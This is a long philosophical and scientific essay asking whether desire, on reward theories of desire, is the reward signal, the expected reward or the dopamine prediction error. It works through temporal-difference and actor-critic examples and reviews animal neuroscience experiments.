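# Reward or prediction error: which signal constitutes desire on reward theories of desire

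## What reward theories of desire say, and the question dopamine raises

Reward theories of desire are philosophical theories on which to desire something for its own sake is for one's brain to treat it as a reward. "Reward" is used here as in the science of learning, where it means whatever drives a certain kind of learning. Fred Dretske proposed an early version in 1988. Timothy Schroeder developed it into a full theory in 2004, and in 2014 he and Nomy Arpaly gave it the form that most philosophers now discuss. The theory relies on research into dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. But dopamine mostly tracks the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and it isn't obvious whether the signal for reward or the signal for this difference should count as the desire.

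Wanting something usually has several effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a woman called Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will still feel the urge. The thought of tea pleases her, its absence bothers her, she keeps thinking about it, and having tea seems like a good idea to her. A theory of desire should explain why these things tend to occur together. It should also identify which of them, if any, make it true that Nora wants tea and which merely tend to follow from her wanting it.

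Most philosophers hold an action-based theory, on which to desire a state of affairs P, such as Nora's drinking a cup of tea soon, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring P about. Warren Quinn raised a well-known objection in 1993, which Pober (2024) retells in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for wanting the radios on. He doesn't seem to want them on, yet the action-based theory implies that he does. Other cases seem to involve desire without a disposition to act. For example, someone can want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of anything she does, which leaves no obvious action for her to be disposed towards. A defender of the theory can call that a wish rather than a desire, but the radio man's case is harder to reclassify.

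On a pleasure-based theory, to desire P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that P and displeasure when it seems that not-P. The theory therefore doesn't attribute a desire to the radio man, who feels nothing. Schroeder objects that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire that occurs when a person seems to be getting what she wants, and an effect can't be its own cause. He also thinks that mild depression dulls our pleasures more than it dulls our desires. A reviewer of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the point about depression unpersuasive, because pleasure theorists were mainly talking about momentary wanting, not lasting attachments. That seems fair, and pleasure-based views still have defenders. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decision making, and that philosophers often conflate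 desires that involve feeling with mere goals.

### From Dretske to Arpaly and Schroeder

Dretske came to desire through another problem, which was what a person's reasons could explain if neurophysiology already explains every movement of her arm. His answer, in the first five chapters of *Explaining Behavior* (1988), depends on a distinction between two sorts of cause. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, but it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. Dretske calls the drop in temperature a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause, and he thinks reasons are structuring causes.

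In animals, learning connects internal states to movements. Suppose a rat presses a bar (M) while a light is on, and food (R) arrives. Some internal state of the rat (C) accompanies the light. If the arrival of R tends to make C cause M, the rat has what Dretske calls a pure desire for R. The desire is that tendency, and it helps explain why the rat now presses the bar when the light is on. What the desire is for depends on which stimulus reinforces the pressing.

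Ludwig objects that we would cite someone's reasons to explain his behaviour even if we were convinced that he had existed for only five minutes and so had almost no learning history. He also objects that reinforcement of this simple sort ties one inner state to one movement, whereas a belief that you have insulted me might lead me to hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Ludwig aims these points mostly at Dretske's account of belief, and says that similar ones apply to desire. They damage the project of explaining actions by the learning that came before them, but do less damage to a more modest idea, also found in Dretske, that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its learning.

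Schroeder developed the modest idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and he argues that reward is the essence of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an organism desires P when it uses representations of P to drive reward-based learning. On his view, desires usually cause action and pleasure, but a desire could exist without causing either.

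In 2014, Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* built a moral psychology on the theory. For them, to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, and to have good will is to have intrinsic desires for the right ends. Both accounts therefore depend on what an intrinsic desire is. In a definition Pober quotes, they say that to have an intrinsic desire regarding P is "to constitute P as a reward". (They treat aversion the same way, with a parallel punishment system.) They need the unusual verb "constitute" because tea is a reward for Nora because of how her brain treats it. Her brain does not discover that tea is a reward, as it might discover that tea contains caffeine.

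In the technical sense, an object or event is a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward in the everyday sense, it doesn't have to be earned. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more or less likely in future, as when a boy learns to speak more in class, and it can happen without the learner's awareness. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner steps towards him, he takes a matching step back, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the reward was either the smile or something it signified, such as his partner's approval. On the theory, it follows that Juan wanted that reward.

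Learning theorists also use "reward" for the amount a learner receives at a given moment for what has just happened, before the amount it expected is subtracted. When Juan sees his partner smile, the smile is a reward in the first sense, and the value it registers as having at that moment is the reward in the second.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Schroeder's 2004 book suspects that part of its argument depends on a pun on "reward". In the ordinary sense, to reward someone is to give her something she desires. In the technical sense, learning theory reveals what reward is. If the two senses are conflated, it seems to follow that learning theory reveals what desire is. The reviewer is right that this would be a bad argument by itself, since the ordinary notion involves desert, or at least conscious work towards a goal, and the technical one involves neither. But Schroeder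 also argues for the same conclusion from facts about the brain, and that argument doesn't depend on the word.

The definition gives the answer Quinn wanted about the radio man, since a bare disposition to turn knobs doesn't make anything a reward. Pober points out that the story could be changed so that the man's reward system produces the right kind of signal whenever a radio comes on, while he still has no pleasure and no reasons. By the definition, he now wants the radios on. Anyone who thought the original man lacked a desire because he lacked feelings will see little difference in the new case.

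### Which desires the theory is about

Arpaly and Schroeder mean their definition to cover intrinsic desires, desires for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is for something as a means, as when Nora wants the kettle on because she wants tea. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he'd lose sleep otherwise. They also describe realizer desires, which are for something that would be an instance of what one wants, not a means to it. Someone who wants to be civil may want to refrain from yelling at a drunk in the street because refraining is a way of being civil. They think instrumental and realizer desires come from intrinsic desires plus beliefs, so a theory of intrinsic desire should be enough.

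They also distinguish standing desires from occurrent ones. A person has a standing desire even while asleep or under anaesthetic. It becomes occurrent when it is active and moving her to do or think something. Ben may want new skates for three months before he buys any, and for most of that time the desire is inactive. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is just a tendency to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against this view, in which Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. The natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what tea was available to her, although she wasn't thinking about it at the time.

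The reward theory is primarily a theory of desires that are both intrinsic and standing, and this has some strange results. Hunger comes and goes, so in Schroeder's book the desire for food is merely instrumental. The intrinsic desire behind it is an unconscious one for the body to stay near certain physiological set-points, including those for blood sugar and salt. This is hard to believe, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether it is really all that a hungry child wants for its own sake when reaching for a roll.

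The restriction to standing desires also has a benefit. How hard a mother works for her daughter's welfare varies with her mood and sleepiness, but how much she wants her daughter to do well presumably does not. On a reward theory, the strength of the desire can be the amount of learning that its apparent satisfaction would cause, which can stay constant while her effort varies. Schroeder can also explain where new intrinsic desires come from. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes just before both. The resulting learning can leave the baby wanting its mother's presence for its own sake, whether or not it ever understood that she was useful.

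### Looking for desire in the brain

Schroeder connects desire to learning through a method that philosophers call natural kindism, though nobody acquires the concept of desire by hearing about reinforcement. A natural kind is roughly a category that scientists need for explaining and predicting things. People could pick out water by its look and uses long before chemists discovered that what they were picking out was H₂O. Natural kindists hope to make the same kind of discovery about the mind. They begin with the familiar effects of a mental state and look for whatever in the brain causes them. If a single kind of thing causes those effects, they identify the mental state with it.

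The search can fail. Paul Griffiths, who developed the method for emotions in the 1990s, concluded that basic emotions like anger have one sort of cause in the brain, while others depend on quite different, more intellectual processes. He compared "emotion" to "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals, and recommended that scientists stop using the word "emotion".

As Schroeder reads the neuroscience, action, pleasure and some aspects of thought and attention have a common cause, the brain's reward system. This system consists of midbrain cells that release dopamine and the structures connected to them, such as the basal ganglia, which help to select and produce movement. Its output is a learning signal. Schroeder concludes that desires are states of a system for reward-based learning, and that the effects by which we recognise desires belong to them only contingently. Arpaly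 and Schroeder say that intrinsic desires "contingently but commonly" cause impulses to act. This commits them to the possibility of a creature that can neither move nor feel but still desires sunny days, so long as it represents and learns in the right way. That sounds absurd at first, but less so to someone who accepts the method of identifying things by their underlying nature. Steam is water too, though it has hardly any of the features by which people first picked water out.

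In 1990, Carolyn Morillo applied the same method to the same dopamine system and concluded that the release of dopamine is pleasure, and that desires are therefore episodes of pleasure. Schroeder instead takes pleasure to be one of the system's effects. The evidence collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours him on this point. Some drugs cause pleasure without going through the reward system, and rats that have lost that system can still enjoy tastes.

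A further question is whether *all* desires are states of the reward system. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose motivation, and rats engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. The reviewer of the 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that these facts show only that desires need dopamine to produce action. Some desires might start outside the reward system, in judgements about what would be best, and affect action through it.

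Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, more radically doubts that talk of beliefs and desires will translate into the terms of neuroeconomics. Neuroeconomists combine economic models of choice with brain recordings, and they explain decisions in terms of a quantity they call subjective value. Hartner concludes only that scientists may end up developing their own concepts, not that there are no desires. If he is right, "desire" could turn out to cover more than one kind of thing, as "jade" covers two different minerals, and the evidence so far doesn't rule that out.

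### Which signal?

Suppose Schroeder is right that desires are states of the reward system. That system handles several quantities, including the reward received, the reward expected, and the prediction error, which is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. Received and expected reward can easily differ. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, but grinding the beans almost certainly isn't. Grinding still has a high expected value because it is a step towards the drink.

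Haas recounts that in the mid-1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely matches a learning rule based on prediction errors. The neurons respond when things go better or worse than expected. Schroeder knew this, and explains in his book that dopamine signals both reward the animal did not predict and future reward it has only just begun to predict.

Suppose Nora makes the same tea every day. The first cup is better than she expected, and her dopamine neurons respond to it. A few months later the tea is just as good, but she now fully expects it to be, so the sip produces little or no prediction error. "Whatever drives learning" could refer to the received reward, the expected reward or the error, because the first two are used to compute the error, and the error then corrects her expectation.

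Nor will it do to point at a burst of dopamine and call that the desire. A burst is over in a moment, and Nora wants tea in her sleep. At best it could be an occurrent desire. A standing desire has to be something that lasts, such as a way in which the parts of the system link up. That still leaves three candidates:

- On the reward view, a desire for P is the standing link from representing P to received reward, which is how Pober interprets Arpaly and Schroeder.
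- On the prediction-error view, a desire consists in the prediction error, or, if it is a standing desire, in the disposition to produce that error.
- On the expected-reward view, which Pober himself defends, to desire P is for the reward system to predict that P will be rewarding.

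## How a learner computes prediction error from reward

Received reward, expected reward and prediction error all appear in temporal-difference learning, a method for improving predictions as the learner goes along. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), many regard it as one of the most influential ideas in reinforcement learning. Sutton (1988) proved the first formal results about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, where his opening example does not involve reward.

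Each day, a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday. With Sutton's method, she learns by comparing each day's forecast with the next day's, rather than waiting until Saturday to correct all of the week's forecasts. If she gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday, then on Tuesday she can already raise the forecast she would make on days like Monday.

Sutton uses a board game to defend correcting one guess by a later guess, even when the true outcome is on its way. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day she reaches it from a position she has never seen before, and happens to win. A learner that used only final outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one. A learner using Sutton's method would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position. That seems right, since one win is weaker evidence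 than a long record of losses.

### One step of an actor-critic learner

An animal has to choose actions as well as make predictions, and Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes a learner with a part for each. The critic estimates the value of each state, which is the total future reward to expect from it, and computes the prediction error. The actor chooses actions, and the error changes which actions it tends to choose. Both parts are inside the animal, and Barto warns against thinking of the actor as the animal and the critic as an observer. The animal probably contains many such systems, only some of which directly control its movements.

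Suppose Dretske's rat, which gets food for pressing a bar while a light is on, has a learner of this kind. One step of learning goes as follows.

1. The rat is in a state, s, in which the light is on. From past experience, the critic's estimate of the value of this state, V(s), is 0.4.
2. The actor selects an action, which is to press the bar.
3. Food arrives, and the rat receives a reward, r, of 1.
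4. The rat is now in a new state, s′, in which the light is off and the food is gone. The critic predicts no further reward from here, so V(s′) is 0.
5. The critic computes the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here that is 1 + 0 − 0.4, or 0.6.
6. The critic updates its estimate by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, and the actor strengthens the rat's tendency to press the bar when the light is on, by an amount proportional to δ.

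The arrow in the critic's rule means that the number on the right replaces the one on the left. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If α is 0.5, the value of the lit state rises by half of 0.6, from 0.4 to 0.7. The actor has its own learning rate and adjusts only the action the rat has just taken.

The discount factor, γ, also lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, the third reward from now counts for 81% of what it would if it came next. If γ is 1, rewards count in full however late they come.

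The formula for δ follows from the definition of value. The value of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, which equals the next reward plus the value of the next state, discounted once. So if the critic's estimates were perfect and nothing happened by chance, V(s) would always equal r + γV(s′), and δ would be zero. When δ isn't zero, two successive estimates are inconsistent, and the critic moves the earlier one towards r + γV(s′). This target is also partly an estimate, but it includes the reward actually received. Barto compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and notes that the estimates converge on the correct values under fairly general conditions.

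Only the critic uses r directly, whereas the actor receives δ. Suppose the rat had groomed itself instead, and the light had gone off with no food. Then r would have been 0 and δ would have been 0 + 0 − 0.4, or −0.4. The rat would have become less likely to groom when the light is on, even though nothing unpleasant had happened to it, only because grooming led to less than the critic had predicted.

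Barto calls r primary reinforcement, which evolution has wired in, and δ effective reinforcement, which changes the actor's behaviour. If r were always zero and the critic's estimates started at zero, δ would always be zero too, and the learner would never change.

There is a practical reason to train the actor on the error. In one of Barto's examples, a monkey reaches for a morsel of food, picks it up and brings it to its mouth, but gets no reward until it tastes the food. If r alone trained the actor, only the last movement would get any credit. Since δ includes the change in predicted future reward, a good reach can produce a positive error immediately. An actor that simply favours actions followed by positive errors will therefore come to act well in the long run.

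Barto treats the reward for a given input as fixed, though he acknowledges that in animals it varies with motivational state. This simplification matters for appetites, because food is presumably less rewarding to a rat that has just eaten.

### The simpler formula

Many descriptions of prediction error, including the rough "reward received minus reward expected", correspond to a simpler formula, δ = r − V(s). The full formula reduces to this one when γ is 0, because the value of the next state drops out. V(s) then estimates only the next reward. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner used an error of this kind in the 1970s to model how animals learn that one stimulus predicts another.

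With the simpler formula, an animal that gets no reward at a given moment can have a positive error only if it was expecting something bad. The full formula also produces a positive error when the animal gets good news before the reward arrives, because moving to a state of higher value makes δ positive even when r is 0.

### A tone followed by juice

Suppose an animal is waiting in a quiet room. At a moment it can't predict, a tone sounds, and one step later it receives a drop of juice with a reward of 1. It doesn't have to do anything, so only the critic matters. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0.

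Each trial has two errors. The first comes when the animal goes from waiting to hearing the tone. There is no reward at this point, so the error is 0 + V(tone) − V(waiting). The second comes when the animal gets the juice. No more reward is due in the trial after that, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(tone).

The value of waiting stays at 0 throughout. Since the tone is unpredictable, most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting, and none of them indicates that juice is close. (Strictly speaking, a learner with γ at 1 would eventually give waiting a high value too, because a tone is bound to come sooner or later. The example avoids this by counting only the reward within a trial and holding the value of waiting at 0.)

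On trial 1 the tone has no value yet, so it produces no error. The juice is a complete surprise, so its error is 1. The critic adds half of that error to the value of the tone, which becomes 0.5. On trial 2 the tone produces an error of 0.5 as soon as it sounds. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 0.5, and the value of the tone rises to 0.75. On trial 3 the error is 0.75 at the tone and 0.25 at the juice.

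| Trial | V(tone) before the trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward is 0 at the tone and 1 at the juice on every trial, while the error moves from the juice to the tone over training. With the simpler formula, the errors at the juice would also have been 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but the error at the tone would have stayed at 0 however long training continued.

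The speed of the change depends on α. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives a similar example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. His update rule has no learning rate, which amounts to setting α at 1, so the mouse learns the full value of the sound from a single piece of cheese. That works if cheese always follows the sound. If it followed only half the time, a learner with α at 1 would swing between fully expecting cheese and not expecting it at all, whereas a small α would keep its estimate near one half.

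Suppose that after long training the tone sounds and no juice comes. The error at the tone is 1, as usual. When the juice is due, r is 0 and the error is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1. The reward is also 0 at any moment when nothing happens, so the missing juice changes only the error. To produce this error, the learner must keep track of time, so that it is in a new state once the juice is overdue. After this error, the critic lowers the value of the tone from 1 to 0.5, so the next tone produces an error of only 0.5.

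The error can also move to an event before the tone. Suppose that, once the animal has learned about the tone, a light begins to come on one step before it. The first time, the light has no value, so the error at the tone is still 1. The next time, the errors are 0.5 at the light, 0.5 at the tone and 0 at the juice. Eventually the whole error occurs at the light. In general, the error ends up at the earliest event that reliably predicts the reward and that nothing else predicts.

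### Why the errors add up to the reward

In the table above, the errors on every trial sum to 1, which is also the reward on every trial. This is an instance of a general identity. Suppose a learner starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, receiving the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ on the way. With γ at 1, the three errors are:

δ₁ = r₁ + V(s₁) − V(s₀)

δ₂ = r₂ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)

δ₃ = r₃ + V(s₃) − V(s₂)

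When we add them up, V(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does V(s₂). What remains is:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + V(s₃) − V(s₀)

The errors on a path of any length likewise sum to the rewards plus the final value minus the initial value. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle terms cancel. In the juice example the initial and final values are both 0, so the errors on a trial must sum to the reward. When the trained animal gets no juice, the errors are 1 and −1, which sum to the reward of 0.

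Sutton already used the idea in 1988, when he rewrote the difference between a forecast and the outcome as a sum of changes in the forecast. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% from Tuesday on, and it rains, Monday's forecast was 50 points too low. That error is the sum of the 25-point rise on Tuesday and the 25-point rise to 100% when it rained.

When γ is less than 1, the same cancellation works if we multiply each successive error by one more factor of γ. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) uses this version to estimate how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still teaches the method.

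The initial value matters more than the juice example suggests. Suppose Nora knows when she wakes up that she will have tea at four, so the value she gives her morning already includes the tea. If γ is 1 and the day goes as she expects, the tea brings its usual reward, but the day's errors sum to zero. Someone with a completely predictable life could have many rewards and no errors. Total error equals total reward only if the learner starts in a state it doesn't already value, or if we count the initial expectation separately.

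Subtracting the initial value doesn't change which course of action is best, however, because two paths from the same state have the same initial value. If they also end in states of equal value, their sums of errors differ by exactly as much as their total rewards. Reward shaping, in which engineers add bonuses to a reward to speed up training, relies on a similar cancellation.

The cancellation also requires each state's value to be the same when the learner enters the state and when it leaves. This is easy to ensure in a learner that stores its values in a table, because each update changes only the entry for the state the learner has just left. In a neural network, the same adjustable numbers produce every state's value, so an update for one state can shift the values of others, and the identity may hold only approximately.

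Networks raise a related difficulty about what counts as the prediction error. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that researchers have used the term in two ways since Sutton's original paper. It can mean the target minus the current estimate, as in the formula for δ above, or the change an update actually makes to the estimate, divided by the learning rate. In a table the two are always equal. On trial 1 of the juice example, the value of the tone rises by 0.5, and dividing by an α of 0.5 gives 1, which is the error at the juice.

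In networks, the signal that causes an update can differ from the measure of the update's effect. Rojas and Lee measured this gap on a pendulum-balancing task and on the Atari game *Breakout*, using learners that estimate the values of actions instead of states. In both tasks, the gap was wider for the more complex network and shrank as learning stabilized. Brains probably resemble networks more than tables, so anyone who identifies desire with the prediction error may have to say which of the two quantities they mean. The signal is the more natural choice because it causes the update.

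Over a trial that starts and ends at zero value, then, total prediction error equals total reward. But the two signals differ in when they occur and what triggers them, and that matters for a theory that identifies what a desire is for by what triggers a signal. The juice triggers the reward signal on every trial. Dopamine neurons behave more like the error signal, which responds to the juice at first and to the tone later, though the animal presumably wants juice throughout.

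The table below compares the quantities at four moments in the example. "Value before" is the value of the state the animal has just left, and "value after" is the value of the state it has entered.

| Moment | Reward (r) | Value before, V(s) | Value after, V(s′) | Prediction error (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising juice, before any training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The tone, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
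| Expected juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omitted juice, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

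## What dopamine neurons carry, and whether the brain has a separate reward signal

When a monkey learns to work for juice, the activity of many of its dopamine neurons is much like the prediction error in the tone example. Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, recorded from 239 dopamine neurons while two macaques learned three tasks. In each task, an instruction light showed which of two levers was correct, and a trigger light signaled the monkey to move. Half a second after touching the correct lever, the monkey got a drop of apple juice.

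While the monkeys were learning a task, 19 of 76 neurons (25%) responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had mastered it, only 14 of 163 (9%) did, though the juice was the same. The neurons that responded increased their firing from about 4.5 to about 15 impulses a second, for less than a tenth of a second.

When a monkey touched the wrong lever, it got no juice. Schultz and colleagues recorded enough of these trials to analyze nine neurons that normally responded to juice. All nine fired more slowly at the moment the juice would have arrived, by 59% on average. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the slowing must have depended on the monkey's own sense of when juice was due.

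The response can also move to a cue, a stimulus that isn't itself rewarding but has come to predict reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey learns to touch a lever for juice when a small light comes on. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fire just after the juice. After several days of training, they fire when the light comes on and no longer respond to the juice. In experiments like this, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons respond, and their firing rises, stays level or falls with the temporal-difference error. The match is less exact for negative errors, because a neuron that fires only a few times a second can't slow down much.

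In the 1993 recordings, the neurons' response to a cue also depended on whether an earlier cue predicted its timing. When the trigger light always came one second after the instruction light, 17 of 35 neurons responded to the instruction and only 3 to the trigger. When the gap varied between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, 28 of 73 responded to the instruction and 36 to the trigger. The formula for δ gives a similar result if γ is below 1, because when the monkey can't time the trigger exactly, it learns from the trigger that juice is now close.

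None of the dopamine neurons kept firing through the gap of about three seconds between instruction and trigger, although the monkey presumably wanted the juice the whole time. Neurons in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives much of the dopamine, do stay active during delays like this. So if the monkey's wanting was a state of its reward system, it probably wasn't the firing of its dopamine neurons.

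### Triggering dopamine artificially

Recordings can show that dopamine neurons fire when learning happens, but not that their firing causes the learning. To test that, an experimenter must make the neurons fire when nothing surprising has happened. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues did this in rats using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can activate them.

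Their experiment relied on an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar water, and a lamp then begins to come on with the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp, because the tone already predicts the sugar and there is no error to drive more learning. In one group, Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to trigger the rats' dopamine neurons for a second whenever they got sugar during the combined cue. When the lamp later came on alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than two control groups did. One control group got the laser but lacked the light-sensitive protein that lets the laser trigger the neurons, and the other was stimulated between trials. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials, but averaged over all three, it just missed statistical significance.

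In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue, but rats whose dopamine neurons fired when the water arrived kept responding to the cue.

Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the laser had made the sugar more rewarding, which would also have produced a prediction error. They paired the stimulation with one of two sugar solutions that the rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that solution.

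Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the same possibility in a different way. In their critical group, they triggered dopamine at the time of food both while the rats were learning about a first cue and after they added a second. If the stimulation is an extra reward, the rats should come to expect it along with the food, so the first cue should block learning about the second. If it is a prediction error, the rats can't come to expect it, because a prediction error is what remains after expectation is subtracted. It should drive learning about the second cue no matter how often the rats have already received the stimulation.

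They found the second result. Among 36 rats, those in the critical group responded to the second cue about as much as to an unblocked control cue. Three comparison groups showed ordinary blocking.

This test only works if the laser overrides the brain's own signal. If the laser instead added a fixed amount, k, to the error when food arrived, and no more reward was due, the error would be r + k − V, where r is the reward from the food and V is the value of the cue. A larger reward, r + k, would produce the same error, and in both cases learning would stop once V reached r + k. The rats' continued learning suggests that the laser drove the neurons too strongly for inhibition from other neurons to cancel it, and that the brain uses dopamine as the error itself, without subtracting expectation again.

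Rats will also press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The stimulation could be acting as a reward or as an artificial prediction error, since the actor in Barto's learner strengthens any action that a positive error follows. Usypchuk and colleagues' laser switched on many dopamine neurons indiscriminately, so they leave open the possibility that some signal reward and others signal the error.

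Dopamine recorded only at the cue can look like a signal of expected reward, because after training the prediction error at the cue equals the cue's value, as with the tone in the earlier example. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) reports that in mice making visual choices, dopamine reflected predicted value before the outcome and prediction error after it. Changing the dopamine signal at the outcome affected the mice's learning, but changing it at the visual stimulus did not.

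### Looking for reward upstream

A brain that computes δ must somehow include received reward in the calculation. The 1997 model assumes that the midbrain receives separate inputs for reward and for changes in expectation. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* (2022) makes a similar assumption, giving dopamine neurons an excitatory input for reward and an inhibitory input for expectation. It also notes that the anatomy of the pathways that might carry expectation is still unclear.

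The reward input is hard to locate because, as Schultz (2015) points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, animals have no sensory receptor for reward like the ones in the eye for light. A drop of juice affects receptors for taste and touch, and the brain has to work out what the juice is worth to the animal.

Eshel and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, studied how dopamine neurons use expectation to calculate prediction error. They gave mice drops of water of various sizes, sometimes after an odour that predicted water and sometimes without warning. Expectation lowered the dopamine response by about the same amount whatever the size of the drop, as expected if the neurons subtract. If they divided instead, expectation would have lowered the response by a fixed proportion, such as half.

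Part of the subtraction came from neighbouring neurons that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. These GABA neurons are active when a mouse expects reward. Exciting them reduced the dopamine response to a surprising reward, and inhibiting them increased the response to an expected reward.

This helps the reward view because it means that received reward makes its own contribution to the response. If the response is reward minus expectation, replacing a small drop of water with a large one increases the response by the same amount whether or not the mouse expected water. If the brain divided reward by expectation instead, the effect of a larger drop would depend on what the mouse expected.

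However, reward can make its own contribution without having its own group of neurons. Anatomists can use a modified rabies virus to find the neurons that connect directly to a chosen type of cell. *Neuroanatomy goes viral!* (2015) reviews this work and describes a study which found that dopamine neurons receive direct inputs from far more brain regions than previously known. The two main groups of dopamine neurons shared most of these inputs.

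In *Distributed and Mixed Information in Monosynaptic Inputs to Dopamine Neurons*, Tian and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons in mice that were learning to predict reward. They found information about received reward (r) and expected reward, each in several regions, and many individual neurons carried a mixture of the two. Some of the subtraction may therefore happen before the signals reach the dopamine neurons, and there seems to be no single place where the brain holds r before subtracting expected reward from it.

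That is awkward for the reward view. In its simplest version, the link from representing P to received reward would end at a group of neurons whose firing increases with reward regardless of expectation. Tian and colleagues' results make a dedicated reward centre unlikely, though they don't rule out some neurons of this kind.

The reward view may not need a separate reward signal. A defender could say that a representation counts as representing P as a reward because it raises the learning signal by an amount that doesn't depend on expectation. Many scattered neurons could do that together. This fits Arpaly and Schroeder's talk of "constituting" P as a reward, which doesn't require the reward to be in any particular place.

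Anyone can calculate received reward, r, from δ and the two values by rearranging the formula, but that wouldn't show that any brain state plays the role of r. Eshel and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the formula alone, because they changed the reward while holding expectation fixed, and the dopamine response changed accordingly. The result supports a distinct contribution from reward, but not a distinct set of neurons that makes it.

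### The dispute over prediction error

The classic experiments used simple tasks, and dopamine neurons' responses are harder to explain in complicated ones. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Nathaniel Daw expected the standard model to explain a colleague's recordings from mice in a virtual maze, but it didn't. Some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues, and others to movement or to features of the cognitive task. Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues have since proposed that each neuron computes an error from the limited information in its inputs, and that the neurons produce the full error as a population.

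Some anatomical evidence supports dividing dopamine neurons into distinct groups. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* (2015) compared eight groups, defined by where they send their signals, and found that the neurons projecting to the back of the striatum had an unusual set of inputs. Recordings from the same area show dopamine activity in response to threats but not to rewards. A theory that treats dopamine as one signal leaves out differences like this.

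Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues (2022) want to replace the prediction-error account. In their model, the animal works backwards from a reward to the events that tended to precede it, rather than predicting forwards from a cue. Dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look for its cause.

Their most striking evidence comes from mice that repeatedly got sugar at unpredictable times. On the standard account, the dopamine response should shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting, which corresponds to a rise in the value of waiting in the earlier example. On the retrospective model, the response should grow, and it did. The Transmitter reports that the retrospective model made better predictions than the standard one in all 11 of their experiments.

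Namboodiri also objects that the classic model requires an animal to track the time since every cue that might predict reward, which he thinks is impossible. And he worries that the model's defenders can fit almost any result by choosing convenient inputs.

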